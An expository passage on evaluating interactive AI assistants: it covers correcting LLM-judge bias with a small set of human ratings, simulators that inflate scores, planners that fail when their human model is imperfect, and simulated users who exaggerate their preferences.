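Other methods use a small amount of human data to correct the biases of simulators and model judges. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to rankings of language models. Suppose a model judge predicts that people will prefer assistant A to assistant B on 60% of 10,000 prompts. People then compare the assistants on 200 prompts and prefer A on 55% of them, but the judge had predicted 62% for those prompts. The judge was 7 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 53%.

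The correction is precise when the judge's errors vary less than people's ratings do. In this example, if the judge and the raters agree on 90% of prompts, 200 ratings are about as informative as 500 would be without the judge. Sargent and colleagues' method gives a poor judge little weight and then relies on the human ratings alone.

In synthetic experiments, the method reduced the cost of evaluation by up to 53%. The researchers also proved that human comparisons chosen partly at random are necessary whenever the judge is imperfect. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) similarly uses simulated participants to make experiments cheaper while keeping their statistical tests valid.

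To apply the correction to interactive assistants, developers would compare simulated and human conversations on the same tasks. They would have to repeat the comparison for each assistant, because a simulator that overstates one assistant's score by 14 points may overstate another's by 5.

### What planning with a human model adds

Every interactive assistant needs live tests, and any assistant trained with a simulator can adapt too closely to it. An assistant that plans with a human model has another problem, because it still relies on that model after training. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that chose its actions by predicting its partner's. It did well when its model was an exact copy of its simulated partner. When the model and the partner were built from different halves of the same recordings, the planner often got stuck in loops and scored far lower, partly because both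 players always chose their most likely action. The agent that had learned its policy with an equally imperfect human model did much better.

Simulated users also make preferences look easier to infer than they are. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) tested algorithms that learn a person's style preferences from their edits. The simulated participants exaggerated their preferences, which made those preferences easier to learn. With real people, the algorithms did not help enough to justify the extra computation. People often cut a passage without rewriting anything, which reveals little about the style they want.

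Such exaggeration makes an assistant overconfident. In the packing example, suppose simulated travellers pick up gear that fits their trip 95% of the time, and real ones do so 75% of the time. After a real traveller picks up two pieces of ski gear, an assistant that learned its human model from the simulation puts the odds of a ski trip at 361 to 1, although the evidence supports only 9 to 1, so it fetches the skis when it should still ask.

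Checking whether the agent's belief is accurate also requires knowing what the person really wants. The Minecraft study assigned people a goal, so the right answer was known, but this approach leaves out people who are unsure what they want or change their minds.

People also change their behaviour as they get used to an assistant, so a human model built from earlier recordings goes out of date. Carroll and colleagues suggest regularly recording new games between people and the current agent and retraining the human model on them. But an agent trained with the new model will behave differently, and people will adapt to that too, so each improvement to the agent may require recruiting participants again.
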